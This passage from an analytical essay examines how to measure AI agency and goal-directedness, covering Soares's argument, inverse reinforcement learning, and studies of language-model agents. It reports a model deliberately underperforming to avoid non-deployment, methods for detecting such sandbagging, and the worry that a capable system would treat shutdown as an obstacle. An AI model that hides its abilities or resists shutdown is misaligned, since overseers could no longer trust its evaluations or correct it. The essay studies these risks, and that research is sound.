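2. Along the way, the system will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. To succeed, it must find a way past each obstacle and then head for the same outcome again.
4. A system that does this reliably wants the outcome, in the behavioural sense.

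The fourth step only applies the definition, and the first two are hard to dispute. Obstacles matter more as tasks get longer. If each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of producing an unforeseen obstacle, and the system fails whenever it meets one, it will finish 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, of tasks with 50 steps, but less than 1 per cent of tasks with 500. If it could get past nine obstacles out of ten, it would finish about 61 per cent of the longer tasks too.

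The argument depends mostly on its third step, which assumes that the system can't overcome unforeseen obstacles without steering towards an outcome. Prepared responses won't help, since nobody foresaw the obstacles. The system could make random changes until something worked, but it would need to check each result against the target, which is a slow way of steering.

Drexler's model suggests a better alternative, in which a person directs the work. Suppose an engineer is building a bridge with AI services. When the ground proves too soft, she asks one service for a new foundation design and another to check it. Neither service needs to have finishing the bridge as a goal. This works as long as she has time to deal with every obstacle. If she hands that job to a coordinating program, the program must keep track of the unfinished bridge and return to it after each setback. The coordinator,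 or the whole collection, then meets Soares's definition. His third step is therefore convincing for a system that completes long tasks alone, but not for every part of a collection that includes people.

The third step may also establish only a quite limited kind of wanting. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives GPS navigation as an example of a system that is somewhat goal-directed but has no drive to preserve itself. A navigation system works out a new route whenever the driver misses a turn, but does nothing to stop her from switching it off. Soares warns that a system good enough at overcoming obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This assumes that the system's goal doesn't include stopping when told to. The assumption may well be true of some future systems, but it doesn't follow from their ability to finish long tasks.

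Soares's argument allows for narrow agents. A chess engine already wants to win, in Soares's sense, within a tiny range. He rules out a system that completes long and unpredictable tasks by itself without wanting anything. A system that answered short questions on every subject could be very broad without wanting anything, since it would rarely meet an obstacle it had to work around. His argument therefore connects wanting with the length and unpredictability of tasks, and with breadth only where long tasks lead a system from one domain into another.

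### Evidence that would favour each side

A system that completed long projects in many domains but didn't persist would be strong evidence that agency and generality are separate. "Didn't persist" needs a careful definition, because a system that gave up at every obstacle wouldn't complete the projects. Researchers could look at what the system did when its operators cancelled a task, blocked a particular method or told it to wait. They would also have to record how often people put it back on course, or they might credit the system with steering that people had done.

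Soares's position would gain support if persistence rose steadily as systems took on longer and more varied tasks, especially if it extended to kinds of obstacle absent from their training. But persistence could also rise because developers want systems that are both versatile and persistent, and train for both. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a capable system to be less persistent and measuring how well it then did on long tasks. If its success fell in proportion, the properties would be hard to separate in practice. If it still finished the tasks but readily stopped on request, Soares's argument would hold only for persistence within a task.

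These tests require a measure of persistence that doesn't simply count successes and that can distinguish a system that won't continue from one that can't. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring coherence, which is the similarity of the goals behind a system's different decisions. According to the essay, greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater coherence.

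## What an observer can learn about a goal from one domain

To measure persistence or coherence, an observer must first know which goal the system is pursuing. This is hard to find out for a narrow agent, because its behaviour in one domain may fit several goals equally well, and it often can't do anything useful in the settings that would distinguish them.

### Goals that recommend the same moves

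Suppose an observer is considering two goals for a chess program. One is to win under whatever rules are in force. The other is to checkmate the opponent's king and keep its own safe from checkmate. If nobody resigns or runs out of time, both goals recommend the same moves in every position of ordinary chess. Bayes' rule multiplies her initial odds between the two goals by

P(moves | first goal) / P(moves | second goal),

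and this ratio is 1 whatever the program plays. After ten million moves, she knows no more about which of the two goals it has than she did at the start.

The observer then tries a second game, with the same pieces, in which a player wins by getting checkmated. The goals of winning and giving checkmate now conflict. Suppose that each turn offers two moves, one serving each goal, and that the program picks the wrong move for its goal 10 per cent of the time. Three moves in a row that help it to win have a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 if its goal is to win, and 0.1³ = 0.001 if its goal is to give checkmate. The evidence favours the first goal by 729 to 1. If a fourth move goes the other way, the ratio falls to 81 to 1.

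This calculation assumes that the program makes few mistakes in the second game, but a narrow agent may have no skill there. If it chooses at random, all three moves will favour the same goal a quarter of the time. An observer who still assumed 10 per cent errors would then calculate odds of 729 to 1 for that goal, even though the moves were random.

An observer can distinguish some goals within a single domain. "Win" and "win without losing the queen" require different moves when the winning move sacrifices the queen, and an observer can set up such a position. But chess moves can't distinguish goals that differ only over things outside chess. A tournament player may want the title, the prize money or the pleasure of beating a colleague, and play the same moves in each case. We could learn more by offering the player money to lose, but we can't test a chess engine this way.

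### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function, which scores states or actions, from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that behaviour in a single environment can fit infinitely many reward functions, even if the agent acts perfectly.

Amin and Singh (2016) argue in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that part of this ambiguity is superficial, because the units and zero point of a reward function are arbitrary. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, since every action then earns the same. The real difficulty is that two different sets of preferences may lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer sees.

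In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or a square y on the way also gives a smaller reward. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, y must be worth something to it, and an observer can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

An experimenter who could build any environment could recover the whole reward function, apart from its units. She would first let the agent choose between pairs of states until she found the best and the worst. For each remaining state, she would offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She could test many states at once and halve the range of α each time,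 so for 100 states and an error of at most 0.01 she would need about 20 environments.

Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. With 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 at best for 25 random mazes. All these mazes belong to one domain, so an observer who chooses her tests well can learn a good deal without leaving it.

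But this method requires an agent that acts optimally in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if she doesn't know how rational the agent is. They model behaviour as a policy π that a *planner* p produces from a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π, and any reward function fits it, given a suitable planner.

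For a chess engine, all the following descriptions predict exactly the same moves:

| What the engine values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Winning | It looks for the moves that serve its values best |
| Losing | It looks for the moves that serve its values worst |
| Making the very moves that it does make | It takes whatever has the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It follows its policy regardless |

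Observing the engine in more environments doesn't help, because each description can be extended to cover them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. The second row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so it is barely longer. The last two rows need little more than a description of the policy, and no pair that produces the policy can be much simpler than that description. Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

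Because of this uncertainty, someone trying to act on the agent's behalf can serve its goals badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy a helper adopts, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that she can't derive from its behaviour. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we share such assumptions.

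An observer can make a reasonable assumption about chess engines. AlphaZero's developers rewarded it for winning, and it would be very strange if training had produced a system that values losing but consistently fails to lose. This is strong evidence, but it comes from the system's history rather than its moves, and it isn't conclusive, since some trained systems have pursued goals that their developers didn't intend. The observer's conclusion can also depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, the triangle that changed balloons midway looked like a device to an observer who assumed that agents never change their goals.

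### An observer who plays worse than the agent

In the calculation with two games, every move was evidence because the observer knew which goal each move served. She often won't know this when the player is stronger than she is. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters cleverer than their author. For example, a club player can predict that a chess engine will beat her, but not which moves it will play. If she could predict every move, she could play as well as the engine.

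An observer can learn something about a program's goal from its results, even if she doesn't understand any of its moves. If it wins game after game, it probably isn't trying to lose. But a game of 40 moves gives her only one result, at the end. Results also can't distinguish between goals that both lead to a win.

In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where a professional would hardly ever play at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had calculated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it.

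An observer might use strong human play as her model of how a system would play if it were trying to win. She would then give AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. A system that placed stones at random would choose the same point with a probability of about 1 in 325, because about 325 points are empty by then. Under her model, random play is therefore about 31 times as likely to produce the move as a player trying to win. The rest of the game would easily outweigh this, but she would still have counted one of AlphaGo's best moves as evidence that it was not trying to win. To avoid this mistake, she would have to work out the best moves from the rules of Go, which nobody can do completely.

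### An observer who lacks the concepts

An observer who had never heard of territory could record every move in a game of Go and still not consider that each player's goal might be to surround more territory than the opponent. No simple mechanical rule would predict the moves well either, so she might conclude that they were random. Experts can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if a program relies on ideas they don't have.

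Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal representations for chess concepts without deciding beforehand what the concepts would be. They kept those that were both new to human chess and teachable. One test was whether another network could learn a concept from example positions.

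The researchers then taught the concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four people are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice at this kind of puzzle. Still, AlphaZero seems to have used some concepts that were missing from expert human play, and the experts could learn at least some of them.

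Human and machine concepts differ, but they can overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can be read from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. Many of them became readable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found more mixed results in a chess network of grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use different concepts or store the same ones in a form that is harder to read.

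The grandmasters knew throughout that AlphaZero was playing to win, even though they didn't understand how some of its moves helped. An observer would miss the final goal only if she had no concept of the outcome, like someone watching Go without the idea of territory. This is unlikely in games that people invented, but it could easily happen with a system working in a field the observer hadn't trained in.

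### Whether there is a fact to discover

In the cases so far, the observer lacked evidence, skill or concepts, but the system might still have had a definite goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their account, a measurement only describes the relation between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it.

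MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' behaviour-based measure of goal-directedness, uses the example of a mouse and cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese, does it want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? Would legally owning the cheese satisfy it? Each answer gives a different goal, and the possible refinements are endless. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in less than a certain time.

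An experimenter could answer many of these questions, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece or making the mouse wait. Because the list of questions never ends, our knowledge of a goal will always be incomplete, but it does not follow that there is nothing to know. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger when the candidate goals predict the same behavior in every situation anyone could arrange, because the choice between them then depends entirely on the observer's assumptions.

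A second mouse causes a different problem. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true. To calculate the best policy for either mouse, an observer must therefore model what each believes about the other, including the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG avoids this by treating everything except one agent as a fixed environment.

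The objection applies to chess, because the best move against a fallible opponent may be a trap that would fail against a perfect one. An observer can treat the opponent as part of the environment, but the engine's score then depends on which opponent she assumes.

They next criticize attempts to find goals inside a system. Two systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a test developed on one may fail on the other. The goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and its internal states would then represent only the colour.

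Rajcic and Søgaard support this part of their case with a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for the general claim that goals can't be found inside systems, because the experiment covered only very simple networks and one way of reading them. Bush and colleagues' success in finding and altering plans inside the Sokoban network also counts against that claim.

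Abel and colleagues similarly argue that all four of their conditions for agency depend on a reference frame. For example, an observer could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network and its source of random numbers, or around only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.

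The term "adaptation" is just as open to interpretation. A chess engine that always plays the same move in the same position adapts in the sense that its moves depend on what its opponent does, but not in the sense of changing its rule for choosing moves. An observer has to decide which kind of change counts before she can say whether the engine meets the condition.

Measurements of agency may still be informative even though they are relative to a choice of utility function and variables. Speed is also relative. A train passenger can be travelling at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to her seat, and both figures are objective. Similarly, anyone who uses the same utility function and variables will calculate a MEG of 0.19 nats for the mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five.

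Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this reply. They ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to use each measure only where it fits, but they don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents, though they admit that these simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

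The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. If one researcher measures a thermostat in one frame and another measures a chess engine in a different frame, both results may be correct, but we can't use them to tell which system is more of an agent.

### Behaviour and internal representations together

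*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what a language model does with what it represents internally. The study tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights are public. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid by the shortest route, using a text map of the whole grid to choose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

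The share of optimal steps fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to have been responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. In one version, the model needed the key to open a locked door on the way to the goal square, and it succeeded every time. This result can't show whether the model pursued the key only to open the door, because a system that had keys as a goal in themselves would also have fetched it. In another version, the researchers removed the door. The model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong steps led towards it. The researchers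 suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. As with the two goals for the chess program, a second environment was needed to reveal this tendency, although both environments belong to the same domain.

Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internal representations with *probes*, small programs trained to extract particular information from a network's internal activity. A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, identifying about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

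The researchers compared the model's mistakes with these maps and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. On this reading, many of the mistakes were sensible steps towards a goal whose position was slightly off in the model's map. The same behaviour therefore looks more goal-directed when an observer measures it against the model's map than against the real grid.

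This is a promising way to interpret mistakes, but the figure is less impressive than it looks. On an open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a step that is wrong on the real grid may easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid and 83 per cent on the reconstructed grid. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the results, but it also gives more steps a chance to count as right.

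Another probe correctly predicted the model's next step 42 per cent of the time just before the model began its written reasoning and 66 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all five of the next steps correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about a longer plan, though not much that the probe could detect.

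Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes found. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer didn't change the chosen step in any of 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once changed the step, at least when they targeted the text of the grid or the point just before the answer. The information that guides the model's choice may be spread over many layers, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map that the probe reconstructed to choose its steps.

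The study covers only one model on small grids that it could see in full. The researchers also tried hiding most of each grid until the model came close, but the model kept retracing its steps and entering known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. The researchers dropped this version of the task because they couldn't tell whether the models were failing to pursue the goal or were unable to reach it.

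## Telling lack of ability from lack of goal pursuit

A system that fails at a task, like the models on Arghal and colleagues' hidden grids, may be unable to do it, or may be able to do it but not be pursuing the goal. A plain success rate can't distinguish these cases because it falls in both, and so does MEG. Similarly, two students can both score 40 per cent in an exam, one after working hard for three hours and the other after leaving as early as allowed.

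Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer the highest probability.

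Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This seems right, but it makes lack of ability hard to distinguish from lack of goal pursuit. A tester has to get a system to try before she can find out what it can do, but she can't tell whether it tried without knowing what it can do.

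### Performance relative to capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares what a system achieves with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance).

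In their notation, this is

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π_c of E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the total reward on the task, π is the system's policy, and π₀ chooses actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π_c with the same level c of the relevant capabilities as the system.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 10, 8, 7 and 5 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Separate tests show that the model can measure blocks well enough to find the two tallest, so its best is 18 cm. It actually stacks the 10 cm block and the 7 cm block, for a height of 17 cm. If this is its typical result, its score is

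(17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose another model measures so badly that its towers would average only 17 cm even if it did its best. If they do average 17 cm, it scores 1. The two models perform equally well, but only the second is doing all it can.

A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 should be impossible, so it indicates that the testers underestimated the system's capabilities.

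### How to estimate what a model could have done

Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. They divided each task into subtasks and tested the models on these separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
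| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find the best arrangement and also build it, one action at a time | The same three, and building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

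The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, and the researchers told the models that they could improve an estimate by measuring again. With one reading of each block, a 7 cm block will appear taller than an 8 cm one about one time in six. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to about one time in 400.

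The researchers ran a simulation to find the denominator for information gathering. It took the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs and gave each a random error, drawn from the errors the model had made when its only task was to estimate a height. It then picked the two blocks that were tallest with these errors included and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions estimates how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the larger task as in the subtask.

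The simulation for cognitive effort randomly generated as many arrangements as the model had managed to list when repeatedly asked for one more. It then added the model's typical errors in evaluating and choosing, and recorded the result. The problem becomes very hard with many blocks, but five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, ignoring the order within each tower.

In the tasks that involved building towers from a plan, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the description of the blocks had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A system that pursues a goal well should recover from the random actions and ignore the irrelevant passages.

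The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

The study excluded runs that a model hadn't finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models and occasional for the smaller ones. But a model that gives up or keeps repeating the same steps may be showing very poor goal pursuit, so the exclusions could have made some of the smaller models look better than they were.

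### Where the models fell short

Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Their scores seemed slightly below 1 (fully goal-directed) on information gathering and the combined task, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm this.

The weakness lay mainly in gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but it went on without doing so and built a worse pair of towers than it could have. In a run of the information-gathering task, the same model measured each of four blocks once, measured the two tallest three more times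 each, and built the best tower, which shows that it was able to repeat measurements.

The goal-directedness scores didn't simply follow performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness because they built towers about as well in the larger task as in the subtask. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built requested towers almost perfectly in the subtask but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

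The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also gave them 15 blocks and made the tower fall once it reached a certain height, to see whether they would rebuild it. The models' willingness to rebuild matched the earlier ranking, except for the Gemini models. The median number of measurements they took when estimating one height also matched it, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The measurement counts should be read with some caution, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count could reflect this rather than diligence.

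Everitt and colleagues take the similar rankings as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The rankings could instead be similar because some models are more prone to finishing quickly, which would lower their scores on every task of this kind. The tasks also share several subtasks and a single environment. Everitt and colleagues say that the measure should ideally cover hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

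Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level that its measuring ability allowed.

### Whether a low score means a lack of effort

The method assumes that short subtasks require less motivation than the full task. If a model is equally careless on both, it will appear fully goal-directed. For example, a model might take only one reading of each block, both when estimating a height and when building a tower. The simulation will then treat one reading as the best the model can do, and the model will score about 1.

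Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that performance fell in the larger tasks. They also tested whether the longer text of a larger task caused the drop, by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. This is good evidence that the models used less of their ability in the larger task, but it doesn't show that they used all of it in the subtasks.

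The method also assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Judging by the researchers' logs, the models almost always did, although all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. But combining steps may be a separate ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, concludes that being good at the subtasks doesn't reliably make a model good at the whole task. For example, a model might be able to measure but be bad at judging how precise its measurements need to be before it starts building.

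Taking the Gemini models through the subtasks doesn't rule out an inability to coordinate them, because the researchers told each model what to do next. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure more is better evidence of low effort, since the model had identified what it needed to do, but it is only one run.

Researchers could narrow down the cause of a failure by giving a model the results of earlier steps, as *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does with models that process images as well as text. The method compares a model's ordinary performance on a step with its performance when given correct or deliberately wrong results from earlier steps. In the blocks task, a tester could interrupt a model after it measured the blocks and tell it the true heights. If the model then built the best tower, the fault was in its measuring. The tester would still have to find out whether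 the model measured badly because it was unable to do better or because it didn't try hard enough.

Another assumption is that no other goal gets in the way. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish tasks promptly, and both conflict with measuring a block nine times. A low score would then reflect a compromise between goals. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. A low score therefore can't show that a model has no goals, or that it pursues its other goals weakly.

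A model may also misjudge what the instructions allow. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test in which agents were asked to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini left it alone 61.5 per cent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8 per cent at its highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than increasing the reasoning. The agents needed a prompt that made clear that making no change was acceptable.

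The eight models in the blocks experiment are now old, but newer ones can also gather too little information. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests language models on long tasks in which they have to discover an environment's rules. In 38 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it failed to use important information it had already found (some runs had both problems). The first pattern resembles stopping after one measurement, but the analysis doesn't compare it with how well the model explores when that is its only task, so it doesn't show whether the model was unable to explore properly or could have done so but didn't.

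### Systems that hide their ability

A model might also do badly in the subtasks on purpose, which is called *sandbagging* and would make the denominator too small. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without this warning, and its written reasoning said that it needed to underperform. The experimenters had given it a goal that depended on deployment and a reason to fail, so the result shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

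Clinical psychologists have a test for people who may be faking poor memory or other impairments. On 100 true-or-false questions, someone guessing will get about 50 right, and will score 35 or lower less than once in 500 attempts. A person with such a low score probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. For the same reason, a clearly negative score on Everitt and colleagues' measure would suggest hidden ability rather than incompetence.

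*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this test to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured answers in particular positions in the list rather than avoiding the correct ones. The test can therefore miss deliberate failure, even a strategy as simple as always choosing the first option.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried to detect underperformance in a more realistic setting. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back, since the training may have taught it something new or shown it what the tester wanted.

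Anthropic checked test transcripts from a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, for signs of sandbagging. According to the web page *Sandbagging*, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. About 600 came from a version of the model trained only to be helpful, because refusals could otherwise lower the scores on biological tasks. This method can catch a model that openly refuses or discusses failing on purpose, but probably not one that convincingly imitates a weaker model.

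### Asking models, and making the tasks easy

Psychologists often measure people's motivation by asking them about it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models, all now old, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly consistent, and were higher for explaining code than for counting to a billion. They also predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average.

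The ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the models' work, as judged by another language model, but this doesn't separate effort from ability. Answers to questions about particular aspects of motivation fell into two groups, one about interest and value and the other about mastery and fear of failure. The two groups were strongly correlated (0.66). A model may therefore report low motivation partly because it expects to do badly, and then do badly because the task is hard.

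Nahum and colleagues' experiments with prompts provide better evidence, because they changed the motivation while keeping the task the same. Telling a model that the work was meaningless or futile consistently reduced its effort and performance. Threats, encouragement and offers of money had mixed effects. This fits Everitt and colleagues' results and suggests that prompts can lower a model's effort and performance more easily than they can raise them.

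Another approach is to make tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure *propensities*, a system's tendencies to behave in particular ways. Suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money, but it prefers red. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red will lead it to choose wrongly. If the blue pot contains $200, only a very strong preference will. An observer can estimate the strength of the preference from the system's wrong choices, because any of these systems can tell which amount is larger.

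More of an ability never hurts, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. The researchers therefore take the probability of success to be proportional to

σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls off near the limits. If there is no upper limit, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes a standard one for ability.

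Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They found that propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds that a propensity may matter greatly in one domain and not at all in another. For example, readiness to answer affected results on question sets in which half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text.

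The four tendencies don't include effort or persistence, but the two-sided formula would suit persistence well. An agent with too little persistence leaves a tower half built, and one with too much could ignore an instruction to stop. Everitt and colleagues' measure doesn't cover ignoring such an instruction unless the reward penalises it.

### A chess engine outside chess

Suppose someone connects a chess engine to the two-block tower task by translating the blocks into a chess position and the engine's moves into actions. The engine can't estimate heights or compare towers, and nothing it knows about chess helps. The best that a system with its relevant capabilities can do is therefore the random average of 15 cm. If it also achieves 15 cm, its score is

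(15 − 15) / (15 − 15) = 0/0,

which has no value. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.

Recording the engine's score as 0 would be a mistake. A model that could build an 18 cm tower but stacked blocks at random would score 0 because it didn't use its ability. The engine has no relevant ability to use, so its failure is no evidence about whether it would pursue the goal. People who think an agent must succeed in many environments can still count the failure against the engine, but they can't support this with the capability-conditioned score.

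The score becomes unreliable before it becomes undefined. If a system's best is 15.2 cm and it achieves 15.1 cm, it scores 0.5. An error of 0.1 cm in its average height could change that score to 0 or 1, and an average over 30 runs can easily be wrong by that much. The measure works best when a system has plenty of ability that it could use or fail to use, so testers should report the denominator along with the score.

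In chess, the engine's score is well defined. If it always plays as well as it can, it scores 1, however strong or weak it is. A version of Stockfish with its strength turned down is harder to classify. It still scores 1 if the strength setting counts as part of the system, because the weaker play is then its full ability, but it scores less if the setting counts as an outside restriction on an engine capable of more. Harding and Sharadin make a similar choice for language models, counting only the trained network as the model and treating the software that prepares its input and selects its output as part of the test conditions.

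Everitt and colleagues suggest that a model's score on one set of tasks can indicate how it will behave on others, and the similar rankings give this some support for language models. By the same reasoning, the engine's perfect score at chess would suggest that it would also do its best at building towers if it were able to. Nobody can test that prediction without giving the engine new abilities, which would make it a different policy from the one that earned the chess score.

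## Whether competence carries over to unfamiliar environments

*Transfer* means that a system's competence carries over to environments it was not trained or tuned on. A chess engine will clearly fail to build towers, but other cases are harder to predict. A program that has practised on 200 mazes may or may not solve the next one, and a system that plays one video game well may be unable to play another. Anyone who thinks an agent must be broadly competent needs evidence of transfer, because developers can make a system look broad by training it on every environment in the test.

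### What testers hold out

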